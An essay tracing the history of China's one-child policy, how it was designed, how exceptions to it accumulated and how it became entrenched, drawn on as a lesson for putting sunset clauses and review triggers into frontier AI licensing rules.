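# China's one-child policy and the case for time limits on frontier AI controls

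## The one-child limit of 1980 and its promised end

China's one-child policy was a set of birth limits, in force from 1980 to the end of 2015, that allowed most couples only one child. Officials enforced it with fines, threats to people's jobs and, in its harsher years, forced abortion and sterilisation. The Communist Party announced the limit in a letter to its members dated 25 September 1980, known as the Open Letter. In it, the Party's leaders raised the prospect of a different policy in thirty years. The change came after thirty-five years, and by then the limit had dozens of exceptions.

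This history bears on some proposals for governing frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. These proposals would forbid a company to train or release such a model without official permission. A supporter can defend this control as a measure for a dangerous period, and an opponent can answer that temporary measures tend to stay. This worry is usually called entrenchment, the process by which a control becomes hard to end even when its original reason has weakened. China's birth limits are a long and well-documented case of a control that its creators expected to end. The lessons of the case depend a good deal on what its creators promised and in what form.

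### Fertility before 1980

The total fertility rate is the number of children the average woman would have if current birth rates at each age continued. Demographers calculate it by adding together the birth rates of women of each age in a single year. Because the figure combines the birth rates of different women and doesn't follow the same women through their lives, *Challenging Myths About China's One-Child Policy* (Whyte, Wang and Cai, 2015) describes it as a projection or estimate, not a statistic. A rate of about 2.1, called replacement level, keeps a population's size steady in the long run. Two children replace their parents, and the extra 0.1 makes up for children who die young and for the slight surplus of boys at birth.

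A country's population can keep growing for decades after fertility falls to replacement level. If the previous generation had large families, unusually many young women are about to become mothers, and even at two births each, births will far outnumber deaths among the small older generation. China was in roughly this position in 1980, when the babies of a 1960s boom were nearing marriage age.

China's fertility rate had already halved before the one-child limit. It fell from 5.8 in 1970 to 2.7 in 1979, according to the sociologist Wang Feng's *Can China Afford to Continue Its One-Child Policy* (2005). Whyte, Wang and Cai put the rate at 2.7 to 2.8 at the end of the decade. During this decline, city couples could still have a second child and rural couples a third.

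The fall came with a campaign that began in the last years of Mao Zedong's rule. In 1971 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to cut annual population growth from 2.5 per cent to 1 per cent in the cities and 1.5 per cent in the countryside by 1975. In 1975 it set lower targets for 1980, of 0.6 and 1 per cent. Officials pursued these targets under the slogan "later, longer, fewer". "Later" meant marrying after 25 for women and 27 or 28 for men in the cities, and after 23 and 25 in the countryside. "Longer" meant at least four years between births, and "fewer" meant at most two children in the cities and three in the countryside.

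Scholars dispute how much choice people had. Whyte, Wang and Cai describe local birth-planning workers who kept records of each woman's contraception and menstrual cycle, pressed women with unapproved pregnancies to have abortions, and threatened to deny household registration, and with it ration coupons and schooling, to a child born over the quota. Doctors sterilised 5.29 million women in 1979, up from 2.51 million the year before, and abortions rose from 5.39 million to 7.86 million. Liang Zhongtang, a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences who took part in the debates of the time, gives a different account. Liang (2009), in *「一胎化」政策形成的時代背景* ("The background to the making of the one-child policy"), treats the government's part before 1978 as advocacy and medical help, and dates compulsion from January 1979. The surgical records weigh against Liang's account. So do interviews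 that Whyte and a colleague held in Hong Kong in the early 1970s, in which people who had left villages in Guangdong were already describing the stricter enforcement. But the two accounts agree on the size and timing of the fall.

Fertility fell less steadily after 1980 than the planners had hoped. It dropped in the first year, rebounded, and then fluctuated for most of the decade. The government caused part of the rebound by revising the marriage law, which made it easier to marry below the ages that the 1970s campaign had insisted on, and the mean age at first marriage dropped by about two years. A lasting decline below replacement level began only towards the end of the 1980s. Whyte, Wang and Cai calculate that at least 70 per cent of the fall since 1970 came before the one-child limit. In 1980 the leaders were therefore tightening a control that had already brought most of the reduction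 it would ever bring, though fertility was still well above 2.1 births per woman and the boom generation had yet to have its children.

### How the leadership settled on one child

The one-child limit grew out of a target for population growth. In February 1978 Premier Hua Guofeng told the National People's Congress that population growth should fall below 1 per cent within three years, the first time a premier had put such a figure into the government's annual report. In June the State Council's birth-planning group, led by Vice-Premier Chen Muhua, met for three days to work out how to reach the target. Liang traces the one-child idea to that meeting but cautions that its original papers are unavailable. The group's report, which the Central Committee circulated in October, recommended one child as best and two at most. In January 1979 a national meeting of birth-planning officials discussed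 draft regulations and called for economic restrictions on couples who had a second child; Liang takes this as the policy's real beginning. By December, Chen was telling officials that "two at most" no longer applied.

Chen's reasons for the limit changed. She first presented it as a way to get population growth below 1 per cent by 1980. In August 1979 she defended it in the *People's Daily*, the Party newspaper, as the main way to reach zero growth by 2000. In February 1980 she argued that 95 per cent of urban couples and 90 per cent of rural ones must stop at one child to keep the population at about 1.2 billion at the century's end. Liang, a long-standing critic of the policy, argues that the 1.2 billion target did not require the limit. Forecasters working from the 1982 census calculated that universal one-child families would give a population of only 1.06 billion in 2000, which left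 room for rural couples to have two. The weakness in this argument is that the room existed only if couples obeyed the limit, and the official count for 2000 was 1.26 billion, above the target even with the limit in place.

Most accounts also give a large role to Song Jian, a missile scientist who turned to population forecasting in the late 1970s. Song's group used control theory, the mathematics engineers use to steer a system towards a target, and ran its projections on computers that ordinary demographers had no access to. Influenced by *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on resource exhaustion for the Club of Rome, the group held that China's ideal population around 2080 was 700 million or less, when the country already had nearly a billion people. Only a fertility rate closer to one child per woman than to two would bring the population down that far.

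Whyte, Wang and Cai call this pseudo-science. The projection method is ordinary arithmetic that starts with the number of people at each age, applies death rates and an assumed birth rate, and repeats year by year. The problem is the figure of 700 million, a judgement about how many people China's resources could support, based on ideas that are now largely discredited. The one-child limit follows almost automatically from that figure, but the computer projections don't support the figure itself.

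The dates favour Liang's conclusion that Song's group supplied publicity and justification for a decision that politicians had already taken. Liang was at the conference in Chengdu in December 1979 where Song's colleague Li Guangyuan won over the audience, partly by promising a hundred-year forecast in under an hour. Newspapers carried the group's results in February 1980, when the Central Committee had already been circulating the one-child recommendation for more than a year. Whyte, Wang and Cai give the projections more weight and call the record of the decision unclear, but they also find that the leadership was considering a one-child rule in 1978.

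Other experts wanted a milder policy, including Liu Zheng and two colleagues at Renmin University in Beijing, who proposed in March 1979 that the government forbid third births and encourage couples to stop at one, without opposing a second. According to *China's One Child Policy at 30* (Wang and Cai, 2010), critics also warned that a one-child rule would be so unwelcome to families who relied on children for labour and old-age support that violence would be inevitable. Later research cited by Whyte, Wang and Cai found that a two-child rule with long gaps between births could have brought fertility to or near replacement level.

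In 1980 the Party's Central Secretariat had its staff convene five meetings on population, with 63 formal participants from government, the natural sciences and the social sciences. Tian Xueyuan, a population economist, drafted the report to the Secretariat. Tian listed five objections that participants raised, and the answers they settled on, in *我国全面实施二孩政策* ("China fully adopts a two-child policy"), an interview credited to the state news agency Xinhua that a newspaper ran on 31 October 2015.

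One objection came from a folk belief that firstborn children were dull, so a nation of firstborns might be less intelligent. The organisers brought in geneticists, who found no evidence for it. Another objection was that the traditional preference for sons would upset the balance of boys and girls. The participants replied that the law should ban medical staff from identifying a fetus's sex without a medical reason. This did not work, and the imbalance grew well before the thirty years were up. By Wang's figures, 108.5 boys were born for every 100 girls in 1982 and 119.2 in 2000, against a normal range of 104 to 106.

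The remaining three objections concerned ageing, a shortage of workers, and the "4-2-1" family, in which one child would eventually have to support two parents and four grandparents. The reply to each was that the problem was decades away. Ageing would not become a problem before the end of the twentieth century. The number of workers would not fall for twenty to thirty years, and if it fell after that, the government could relax the limit. The 4-2-1 family would not become common within one generation, because the parents of the first only children had brothers and sisters of their own. Participants had considered the limit's main long-run side effects and accepted them on the understanding that it would end in time. Tian recalled that they saw its duration as the crucial choice, since a short limit would achieve nothing and a long one would make the side effects serious.

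### The thirty-year sentence

The Central Committee addressed the Open Letter to members of the Party and its Youth League. The next day the *People's Daily* printed it under a headline calling on all of them to have only one child (Xie, Wu and colleagues 2010, *回眸与思考*, "Looking back and reflecting"). The letter was worded as an appeal, asking members to take the lead and to spread the message among the public with "patience and care" (English version in The China Project's *One of the most troubling social policies of modern times*).

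Zuo and Yang, in *Time to drop the one-child policy*, quote the Letter's forecast that at 2.2 children per couple China would have 1.3 billion people in twenty years and 1.5 billion in forty. The goal was to keep the population under 1.2 billion until the end of the century. The Central Committee argued that faster growth would use up savings the country needed for investment, leave little more than 1 *mu* (about 667 square metres) of farmland per person, and deplete water, forests and energy supplies.

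In Wang's translation, the Central Committee said that "a different population policy can be adopted" after thirty years, once the acute pressure of population had become "less severe". Zuo and Yang translate the condition more cautiously, saying that the problem "may have been eased" by then. Both translations say that the policy "can" change, not that it will. The Committee forecast that the problem would ease and allowed for a new policy, but it didn't commit anyone to act in 2010 or say what should happen if the problem eased sooner or failed to ease.

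Many later accounts are firmer than the Letter, and often say that China formally adopted the one-child limit as a temporary measure. For example, Antoaneta Becker, a reporter for the news agency IPS, quotes the economist Hu Angang as arguing in December 2009 that the Letter fixed the policy's duration at thirty years. The abstract of *The Evolution of the One-child Policy in Shaanxi, 1979–88* also summarises the policy as a programme of "20 to 30 years' duration".

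Tian's account makes it harder to call the limit "temporary", though it also shows that people had a time limit in mind. He recalled the participants agreeing that the limit should govern the childbearing of one generation, which they took as about 25 years and at most 30, rather than last three to five years or fifty to a hundred. Tian wrote the report, so he is the best-placed witness. But he was recalling events from 35 years earlier, had campaigned since 2009 to change the policy, and had himself published an article on population targets with Song in March 1980. He also said that many of the other participants had died. Still, his figure fits the thirty years in the Open Letter, which was written at the time. The evidence suggests that the limit's designers meant it as a special measure lasting one generation but never made that intention a rule.

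Other leaders later described the policy's duration differently. In 1984 the Central Secretariat told the birth-planning commission, in an internal notice, that the current policy belonged to one "historical stage" and could be improved as the economy developed. In December 1986 the premier, Zhao Ziyang, said that it would not change for the next ten-odd years, which Liang reads as meaning until about 2000. It was also unclear when the thirty years began. They would end almost two years earlier if counted from the January 1979 meeting than if counted from the Open Letter.

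The promise had no expiry date in law. A statute with a closing date ends unless someone renews it, but this promise was made in an appeal to Party members, so the policy simply continued when September 2010 came. Wang and Cai noted that month that nearly two thirds of Chinese couples were still limited to one child.

The Central Committee also gave no fertility rate or growth rate at which the problem would count as "less severe", and Chen's changing reasons had suggested several possible measures. Tian judged that China had essentially brought its high fertility down by 1992. *Family Planning in China*, the government's 1995 white paper, opened by calling excessive population growth an extremely serious problem facing the world. With no agreed number, an official could accept Tian's point about fertility and still hold that the job was unfinished.

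Finally, no person or body had a duty to take up the question when the time came, and the reminder came from individuals. Tian said he wrote in the *People's Daily* in 2009 because he had been the youngest participant in the 1980 meetings and wanted readers to know that the participants had discussed a thirty-year limit. The government took another six years to act, for reasons that lie in the politics of the 2000s and 2010s.

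Defenders of the policy can fairly reply that an appeal suited a measure whose effects no one could foresee, and that leaders who had promised an end date might have had to break the promise. The scholars whom Xie, Wu and colleagues brought together for the Letter's thirtieth anniversary agreed that the limit had been necessary for China's economic reforms, but faulted its makers for overrating population as a cause of development. A person can agree that the limit was necessary and still think that somebody should have had to decide, in 2010 or earlier, whether to keep it.

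### Into the constitution and the law

The thirty-year timeline stayed in a letter, while the duty to limit births was written into increasingly authoritative documents. Liang points out that Party and state texts only ever "advocated" or "encouraged" one child, which later allowed officials to deny that a one-child policy had ever existed. Local birth-planning offices nevertheless enforced the limit as a requirement, and the central leadership let them do so. But the central texts contained no compulsory one-child rule to which anyone could have attached an end date.

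Article 49 of the 1982 constitution made birth planning, which official translations usually call "family planning", a general duty of both husband and wife. The article sets no number of children and no time limit, so accounts that say the one-child policy itself entered the constitution that year overstate the point a little. Within about two years of a letter that anticipated a different policy, couples had a permanent constitutional duty to follow whatever the policy was. Provincial regulations then filled in the detail, and Liang reports that the provinces had completed theirs by about 1992.

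A national statute, the Population and Family Planning Law, took effect only on 1 September 2002, almost 22 years into the promised thirty. Wang credits it with making coercion in birth control a criminal offence, and sees it as the high point of a shift since the mid-1990s from compulsion to health services. That was a real gain for families facing local officials. But Article 18 also committed the state to keeping the existing birth policy stable and continuing to advocate one child per couple, with provinces setting the conditions for second children. The legislators set no end date and scheduled no review for 2010. When the law took effect, fertility had already been below replacement level for about a decade.

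### Devices for ending a control

Lawmakers in other countries have written time limits, reviews and records of exceptions into laws themselves, and controls on AI could include the same provisions.

- A sunset clause is a provision that ends a law or power on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it.
- A review trigger is a stated condition that, once met, forces a decision on whether a control continues.
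- An exception register is a central, public list of every exception to a rule, with its holder, reason, scope and end date.
- A licensing regime for AI is a system in which a developer may not train or release a covered model without official permission.
- A compute threshold is an amount of training computation, counted in operations, above which a rule applies to an AI model.

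## How the exceptions accumulated

The 2002 law left the provinces to set the conditions for a second child, which they had already been doing for eighteen years. By then nearly two thirds of the population lived under a looser rule than one child per couple, yet most couples who obeyed the rules would still have had only one child.

An exception lets a particular group do what a rule still forbids for everyone else. Repeal ends the rule for everybody, and a change to the rule replaces its general standard, as when China moved from one child to two in 2016. Under non-enforcement, the rule remains on paper but officials stop applying it. This was common in Chinese villages, but it gave couples little security. A couple with an exception had official permission for a second child, while a couple who had been let off by a friendly village leader could still be fined by the next one.

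The definition gets harder to apply when an exception covers more people than the rule. This happened with the 1.5-child rule, which let rural couples have a second child if their first was a girl. It became the usual rule in most of the countryside, but it formally remained an exception because the central leadership still advocated one child and required couples to get approval for another.

### From hardship cases to the 1983 campaign

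The Open Letter already contained exceptions. Couples with real practical difficulties could have two children if they met the policy's conditions, though never three, and ethnic minorities could expect somewhat looser limits. Feng, Ma and Leng (1999) point out in *50年来中国生育政策演变之历史轨迹* ("The historical course of China's birth policy over fifty years") that the government had not promoted birth planning among minorities in the 1970s, so for them even the looser limits were partly a tightening. They estimate that women who followed the 1980 rules exactly would have had between 1.05 and 1.10 children on average.

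Within a year of the Open Letter, the Party's Central Secretariat was looking for a way to loosen the rural limit. In September 1981 it considered two plans. One would have encouraged rural couples to stop at one child but allowed all of them two. The other kept one child as the standard and let couples with a first-born daughter apply for a second. That December the leadership consulted the provincial Party secretaries. According to Liang, most wanted strict control and none argued for relaxation. The leadership dropped the general two-child plan and chose the exception for couples with a first-born daughter.

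The directive of February 1982 vaguely allowed a second child to rural couples with "real difficulties", which Liang reads as a veiled reference to couples with one daughter. Most members of the birth-planning commission's leading group had opposed mentioning these couples openly, because they thought it would strengthen the preference for sons. Officials who favoured a strict limit used the vague wording to turn such couples down. A later circular listed ten situations that justified a second child, but the commission estimated that all ten together came to only 5 per cent.

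Meanwhile, the economic reforms were returning farming to individual households, which made children, especially sons, more valuable as labour. Rural fertility rose from 2.48 children per woman in 1980 to 3.32 in 1982, though earlier marriages account for part of the rise. Peasants forged sterilisation certificates, had contraceptive devices removed or fled to remote areas, the Los Angeles Times reported in May 1985 in *China Eases Rule Limiting Rural Couples to 1 Child*.

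The government responded with the campaign of 1983. *Birth Planning Between Plan And Market* (White, 1991) describes how outside work teams went into villages to pressure couples and reluctant local officials. The campaign targeted every couple under forty with two or more children for sterilisation. Whyte, Wang and Cai count 20.7 million sterilisations, 14.4 million abortions and 17.8 million insertions of intrauterine devices that year. About 96 million children were born in China from 1979 to 1983, or some 19 million a year, so doctors sterilised more people in 1983 than were born in a typical year of the period. Wuhan had budgeted 600,000 yuan for all its birth-planning work in 1983 but spent a million on the sterilisation campaign alone.

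The campaign was too harsh to repeat for long. Central offices received many letters of complaint and inquiry, which peaked in 1983 and had fallen by three quarters by 1985. White attributes the loosening that followed the campaign to this backlash and to the leaders' fear of unrest in the countryside, where they needed economic reforms to succeed.

### Small holes and big holes

On 13 April 1984 the Central Committee approved a report from the State Family Planning Commission, the national agency for birth limits, and circulated it as Central Document No. 7. The commission's leaders took the blame for the violence and admitted they had thought "the appearance of coercion was unavoidable" because the task was so heavy. The document raised the share of couples who could have a second child from under 5 per cent to about 10, and promised further increases as third births declined. It also barred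 officials from punishing families by taking away their basic means of farming or subsistence.

Officials summed up the approach in a slogan about opening small holes to close big ones. The small holes were permitted second births, and the big ones were third births and unauthorised second births. The planners expected a fall in large families to offset the second births they permitted. Shen Guoxiang, the commission's deputy director, told the *Los Angeles Times* in 1985 that about 60 per cent of newborns were first children and 20 per cent were third or later children. Fertility stood at 2.07 children per woman, and Shen thought a rate of 1.7 would keep the population to 1.2 billion in 2000. If officials could reach that rate by preventing third births, they could then begin to allow every couple two children.

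The document's longest-lasting effects came from its instruction that provinces draw up regulations to suit local conditions, with the approval of the provincial government and the standing committee of the provincial legislature. Local lists of exceptions soon followed. In August 1984 the north-eastern province of Jilin allowed a second child to, among others, some disabled ex-soldiers and a peasant who was the only one of several brothers able to have children. In Mian county, in Shaanxi province, the rule depended on the terrain. Couples in the valleys could generally have one child, couples in the hills could have a second if the first was a girl, and couples in the mountains could have two.

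The most important exception was at first confidential. The internal notice of 1984 that placed the policy in one "historical stage" also said that most rural areas should gradually allow a second child after a first daughter. According to Liang, the Secretariat told officials to apply this without publicising it. A peasant couple therefore had no public text to cite if the local office refused them. Shen could also maintain that the policy had not really changed, since the leaders had already allowed for practical difficulties in 1980.

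According to White, the exceptions expanded quickly. The allowance for second births in the countryside rose to 20 per cent of one-child households in 1985 and 50 per cent in 1986, when couples with one daughter became an official category. By 1988 fourteen provinces and autonomous regions had adopted the exception for these couples. Until May of that year, local officials could withhold it by doing nothing. The commission then declared it national policy and required any locality that wanted a stricter rule to apply for permission.

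Birth rates rose in 1986 and 1987, and critics in the press blamed the concessions. One openly called for coercion against peasants who resisted. The Politburo's Standing Committee, the Party's highest decision-making group, had already reaffirmed the exception for couples with one daughter in March 1988. Its members said the exception made the rural policy easier to carry out, prevented the killing of baby girls, improved China's reputation abroad and reduced third births. The leadership repeated its support for the "existing policy" in 1991, after a census found more people than expected. Feng and colleagues think this insistence on stability was necessary to prevent a return to the strict rule. But officials who had to defend the exceptions as part of the existing policy were also defending the one-child limit.

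### Twenty-two ways to qualify

*China's Local and National Fertility Policies*, by the demographers Gu, Wang and colleagues (2007), was the first public tally of the provincial rules. It reduced more than a hundred articles in the regulations on who could have how many children to 22 distinct grounds for a second child, and sorted these into four groups.

- Grounds based on sex or family structure covered rural couples with one daughter and people who were themselves only children.
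- Economic grounds covered underground miners, fishermen and farmers in mountainous or poor areas.
- Political, ethnic and social grounds covered minorities, returned overseas Chinese, the only child of a revolutionary martyr, and a man who moved in with his wife's family.
- Grounds of replacement or entitlement covered couples whose first child had died or was disabled, remarried couples, and couples who conceived after adopting a child because doctors had judged them infertile.

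Each permission came with its own conditions. Beijing required at least four years between the two births and a mother aged 28 or older. *When the Last Big Arrow Was Loosed* (Li, Maruyama and Zhang, 2026), an economic study of the exceptions, found that by 1998 every province had set a minimum gap, a minimum age or both. Some provinces classed a couple as rural based on the wife's household registration, while others required both spouses to be registered as rural. Officials therefore needed nearly as many records to apply an exception as to apply the limit.

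The number of grounds for an exception is a poor guide to how strict a province's limit remained. Jiangsu, a province of 72 million people, recognised fourteen, among the most of any province, but still held almost everyone to one child because it gave no general exception to rural couples with a daughter. Hainan recognised only seven, but one of them covered all rural couples.

Provinces could also withdraw exceptions. Li and colleagues found that in 1990 Gansu and Henan stopped allowing rural couples to have a second child when both spouses were only children. Gansu restored the permission in 2003 and Henan in 2012. Guangdong had a two-child policy when White surveyed the provinces in 1989, but by the late 1990s rural couples there could have a second child only if their first was a girl.

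### Adding up the rules

Demographers measure the combined effect of these rules with policy fertility, the average number of children per couple if everyone obeyed the local rules exactly. Gu and colleagues calculated it for 420 prefecture-level units, the tier of government below the province, using figures from local birth-planning offices on the share of people under each rule in 1999. They left out Tibet for lack of data.

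The calculation for the 1.5-child rule also needs the share of first children who were girls. Among first births there were about 107 boys for every 100 girls, so 100 out of 207 first children, or 48.3 per cent, were girls. Couples under this rule would therefore have had 1.483 children on average.

| Rule | Share of people | Children per couple | Share × children |
|---|---|---|---|
| One child | 35.4% | 1 | 0.354 |
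| 1.5 children | 53.6% | 1.483 | 0.795 |
| Two children | 9.7% | 2 | 0.194 |
| Three children | 1.3% | 3 | 0.039 |
| All | 100% | | 1.382 |

Gu and colleagues then multiplied by 1.06 to allow for couples who could have another child because one of theirs had died or was severely disabled, or because they had remarried. They report a result of 1.47 children per couple, far below replacement level.

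On the same figures, 63 per cent of couples would have stopped at one child if everyone had obeyed the policy. They comprise the 35.4 per cent of couples under the strict rule and the 27.7 per cent who were under the 1.5-child rule and had a boy first (51.7 per cent of the 53.6 per cent under that rule). About 36 per cent of couples would have had two children and 1 per cent three. China never had perfect obedience, although recorded fertility in the late 1990s was close to the policy level.

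Policy fertility also varied widely by place, from 1.06 in Shanghai and Jiangsu to 2.37 in Xinjiang, in the far west. About 70 per cent of couples in the prosperous east would have had one child, compared with 57 per cent in the west.

Some accounts put the 35.4 per cent figure in the wrong decade. doc.surf's *One-child policy*, a copy of an encyclopedia article, gives it as the share of the population still subject to the original restriction by 1984. The quota for second births was still about 10 per cent that year, so the strict rule must have covered far more people. The wrong date makes the retreat look almost immediate, when it took several years of bargaining between Beijing and the provinces.

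The official estimate for 1990 was higher than the one for 1999, at 1.62 according to Feng and colleagues and 1.64 according to Gu and colleagues. The commission based the 1990 estimate on reports from local officials, a different method from the one used for 1999, so the lower 1999 figure cannot safely be taken as evidence that the policy tightened. The rise from the 1980 level is too large for the difference in method to explain.

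### What the 1.5-child rule did to families

Parents whose first child was a girl were allowed one more birth, which was their last lawful chance to have a son. Some used prenatal tests and aborted female fetuses. Gu and colleagues say that the rule contributed "to some extent" to the rising surplus of boys, which they attribute mostly to sex-selective abortion. Their figures from the 2000 census are consistent with this. There were 107 boys per 100 girls among first births, which is close to normal, but 119 among all births, so the surplus must have come mainly from second and later births.

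It is harder to say what would have happened under a strict rule. Parents with only one permitted birth would have had a reason to select for sons in the first pregnancy, or to harm a first-born girl. The Los Angeles Times' *China Tightening Rural Population Control Program* cited a women's association in Chongqing that counted 2,800 cases in 1984 of drowned baby girls or mistreated mothers of girls. The 1.5-child rule probably protected some first daughters but harmed some second ones. It also officially recognized the idea that a family with only a daughter was incomplete, as the commission had feared in 1982.

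The concessions' effect on the number of births is disputed. Feng and colleagues point out that fertility averaged 2.64 in 1981–83, under the strict rule, and 2.40 in 1985–90, after the concessions, and conclude that a policy closer to what people wanted produced fewer births. But much else changed between the two periods. For example, couples who had married early and hurried to have children in 1981 and 1982 had fewer left to have later in the decade.

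Chan (2011), in *China's One-Child Policy, Fertility, and the '1.5-Child Policy'*, used provincial data from 1979 to 2000 and found that the 1.5-child policy had only weak effects on the overall birth rate. It had a stronger effect on the share of births that were second or later children. Chan argues that many rural families were already having a second child and paying the penalty, so the exception mainly transferred wealth to them by removing that penalty. Chan says the result needs to be confirmed with data on individual families.

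Li and colleagues use such data, from a national household survey, and reach a different result. They followed couples with one child year by year, worked out from the provincial rules when each became eligible for a second, and compared eligible couples with those not yet eligible. Eligibility raised the chance of a second birth by 7.1 percentage points a year, and the increase lasted at least a decade. The effect was largest for the early rural exceptions and for couples whose first child was a daughter.

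Part of the disagreement comes from what each study measured. Chan looked at all births in a province, most of which were first births or births to families that the exception didn't affect, while Li and colleagues looked only at couples deciding whether to have a second child. Chan's explanation is still possible, because about 5 per cent of the ineligible couples in Li and colleagues' data had a second child in any given year. Their dates are also questionable, since they put the exception for couples with one daughter in Henan in 2012, although Gu and colleagues had found it in the province's regulations in the late 1990s. But counting eligible couples as ineligible would tend to make the measured effect too small. The household evidence is the better guide to how couples responded, and it means the exception did more than cancel fines.

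### Whether the exceptions weakened the limit or preserved it

On one reading of this history, the exceptions had largely ended the limit in the countryside long before anyone announced its end, and the leaders were cautious mainly in what they said in public. White describes the rule in most areas by 1989 as a "one-son or two-child" policy, and estimates of policy fertility, which rose by about half a child per couple between 1980 and 1990, support that description.

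Liang takes the opposite view, that the policy after 1982 compromised with the one-child rule and corrected it but never rejected it. Shen made a similar but more practical argument in 1985, that rural officials who had refused to enforce a flat limit would now comply because being able to grant some second births made their job easier. Shen also conceded that some officials might favour their friends and relatives. Gu and colleagues add that local rule-making made the provinces partly responsible for carrying out the policy.

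After 1988 the leadership treated the exceptions as settled, some provinces withdrew permissions, and at the end of the 1990s most couples were still officially limited to one child. This fits Liang's reading better than the view that the exceptions were steadily weakening the limit until little of it was left, in which case the lists should have kept growing. The exceptions went largely to the people who had resisted most effectively, which reduced the pressure for a general change. City residents got almost nothing, because they were easier to watch and those with state jobs could lose them for an unauthorised birth. Later concessions took the same form. In 2012 Nanjing set out seven situations in which parents could have a second child (US Congressional-Executive Commission on China, 2012), and the national relaxation of 2013 added one more exception.

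Whether the exceptions were a mistake depends on what the leaders would have done without them. They might have adopted the general two-child rule they had considered in 1981, in which case the exceptions delayed a better policy by decades. But they might instead have kept repeating the 1983 campaign, and the exceptions would then have spared millions of people from forced surgery. This harsher outcome is hard to rule out because the provincial secretaries opposed any relaxation in December 1981.

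## Why the limit lasted thirty-five years, and what ended it

The one-child limit lasted more than twenty years after Chinese fertility fell below replacement level in the early 1990s. The exceptions made it easier to enforce and to live under, but they don't explain why it outlived its purpose. Wang, Cai and Gu (2013), in *Population, Policy, and Politics*, treat its persistence as a separate puzzle from the better-known one of why China chose such an extreme measure.

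A rule can be entrenched legally, administratively and intellectually. Legal entrenchment puts the rule into a text that few people have the power to change. Administrative entrenchment makes jobs, budgets and careers depend on it. Intellectual entrenchment leads people to take the need for the rule for granted, often because of figures from the agency that runs it.

The legal form of the limit mattered least in China. The constitution made birth planning a duty, and the 2002 law committed the state to its existing policy, but neither was much of an obstacle for leaders who wanted a change. The Party announced a two-child rule in October 2015, and the legislature amended the law by the end of December. The constitution didn't need amending because it had never specified a number of children.

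### An agency with staff in every locality

Birth planning began as a branch of the health administration and moved to a separate commission in 1981. By 2005 the commission employed more than 500,000 people, and another six million helped carry out its work locally (Riley 2017). Together they made up about one in every 200 people in the country. Riley's Oxford thesis, *The Experiment of Eight Million People*, draws on internal Party documents and interviews with Chinese scholars and officials. Joan Kaufman, formerly of the Ford Foundation, an American charity that funded some of the commission's reforms, told Riley that population policy was the commission's "whole raison d'etre".

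The commission's goal also became one that it could never complete. In the 1980s officials aimed for a population of about 1.2 billion in 2000. Once fertility was low, they adopted the goal of "stabilising" it at that level, which Zhang Weiqing, the minister in charge, described in January 2004 as the main task. Officials could then cite low births as evidence that the policy was working and rising births as evidence that the country needed it more than ever.

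Meanwhile the commission became easier to defend. In the mid-1990s it banned seven practices, among them beating offenders, destroying their houses and punishing their relatives. The ban was an improvement for families, but it also removed some of the strongest reasons for closing the commission. In 2003 the government renamed it and widened its responsibilities to include population ageing and the surplus of boys, two problems the limit had made worse.

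Some people in the commission did not want to keep the limit. In 2000 the commission entered a new partnership with the Ford Foundation that included a study of possible reforms, including a two-child rule. Zhang Erli, who had run the commission's planning and statistics department, joined the scholars who carried out the study.

### Fines and promotions

Couples who had a child outside the rules had to pay a fine, which officials later called a social maintenance fee. Local offices often set it at a large part of a couple's annual income and could collect it for up to fourteen years. One Shenzhen couple received a bill of 267,918 yuan (US$43,450) for a second child, according to a 2014 report by the CECC, the US congressional commission on China. The money mattered to local governments because their funding from higher levels of government often fell short of their costs. Riley cites an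 estimate that fines brought in as much as $320 billion between 1980 and 2012, along with reports that officials kept much of the money for themselves.

Officials' careers also depended on the limit. Under the "one-vote veto", which the leadership introduced in 1991, an official who missed the local birth target could lose a promotion or their job, however well the local economy was doing. Until then, the main burden of enforcement had fallen on grassroots workers, most of them middle-aged women. Whyte, Wang and Cai describe how this burden passed to local Party secretaries, who had far more power. They see a jump in abortions, sterilisations and other birth-control operations in 1991 as the veto's first effect.

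A local government earned money from each birth over the quota, but its Party secretary could be penalized if there were too many. Officials could avoid this conflict by collecting the fine and leaving the birth out of the statistics. The resulting doubt about China's true fertility rate helped the commission dispute evidence that its work was done.

Fines and the veto explain a good deal about how harshly officials enforced the limit, but it is harder to show that they kept it in place. Other scholars of Chinese social policy have found local officials obstructing reforms that threatened their interests. Riley looked for such obstruction and found that some two-child pilots survived only because local officials fought for them. The pilot counties weren't typical, since their officials had chosen to take part. But the demographer Zheng Zhenzhen visited several places after the first national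 relaxation in 2013 and also found local officials happy with the change.

### Where the 400 million came from

The commission's best-known argument for its own work was that birth planning had prevented 400 million births. Zhang Weiqing gave this figure in *Qiushi*, a Party journal, in May 2006. He was counting from 1970 to the end of 2005, and he attributed all of the prevented births to government programmes rather than economic development.

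The figure came from a study the commission sponsored in the late 1990s. The researchers drew a straight line through adjusted crude birth rates (annual births per thousand people) for 1950 to 1970 and extended it to 1998, which gave a rate of 29.71 for 1990 and 28.43 for 1998. They treated the line as the path China would have followed without birth planning, converted the gap between it and the actual rate into births for each year, and added up the years. The total was 338 million, which officials later raised to 400 million as more years passed. In 2009 a vice-minister repeated the figure at the UN climate conference in Copenhagen. By then officials had moved the starting date from 1970 to 1980 without changing the total, so the one-child limit was also credited with the births said to have been prevented in the 1970s.

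Whyte, Wang and Cai reject the claim for three reasons. First, it relies on a straight line that assumes birth rates would have drifted down very slowly for decades. They compared the line with sixteen countries that had similar birth rates in 1970 and no compulsory birth control, including Brazil, Thailand and South Korea. The average rate in those countries fell from 35.55 in 1970 to 21.96 in 1998, which is 6.47 below the line. In a country of about 1.25 billion people, that gap is roughly 8 million births in 1998 alone, all of which the study had credited to birth planning. Second, most of the fall in fertility came before 1980, and the smaller generation of the 1970s later had fewer children as well. Third, China's economy grew much faster than those of the sixteen countries, so its birth rate would probably have fallen further than theirs.

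The line fit poorly even for the years it covered. China's birth rate fell from 34.0 per thousand people in 1957 to 18.2 in 1961, during the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, then rose to 43.4 in 1963. A straight line through figures that vary this much is a poor guide to the next thirty years.

Daniel Goodkind, a demographer at the US Census Bureau, nevertheless reached a similar total by a different method. He estimated in *Demography* in 2017 that the one-child limit alone had made China's population 400 million smaller by 2015, and that birth planning since 1970 would make it about a billion smaller by 2060. He compared China with the same sixteen countries and with Vietnam, which had a two-child limit and enforced it less harshly. He argued that China reached very low fertility two or three decades earlier than expected for its income, and that without the one-child limit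 births would have rebounded after 1979, because families were getting their farms back and couples could marry younger.

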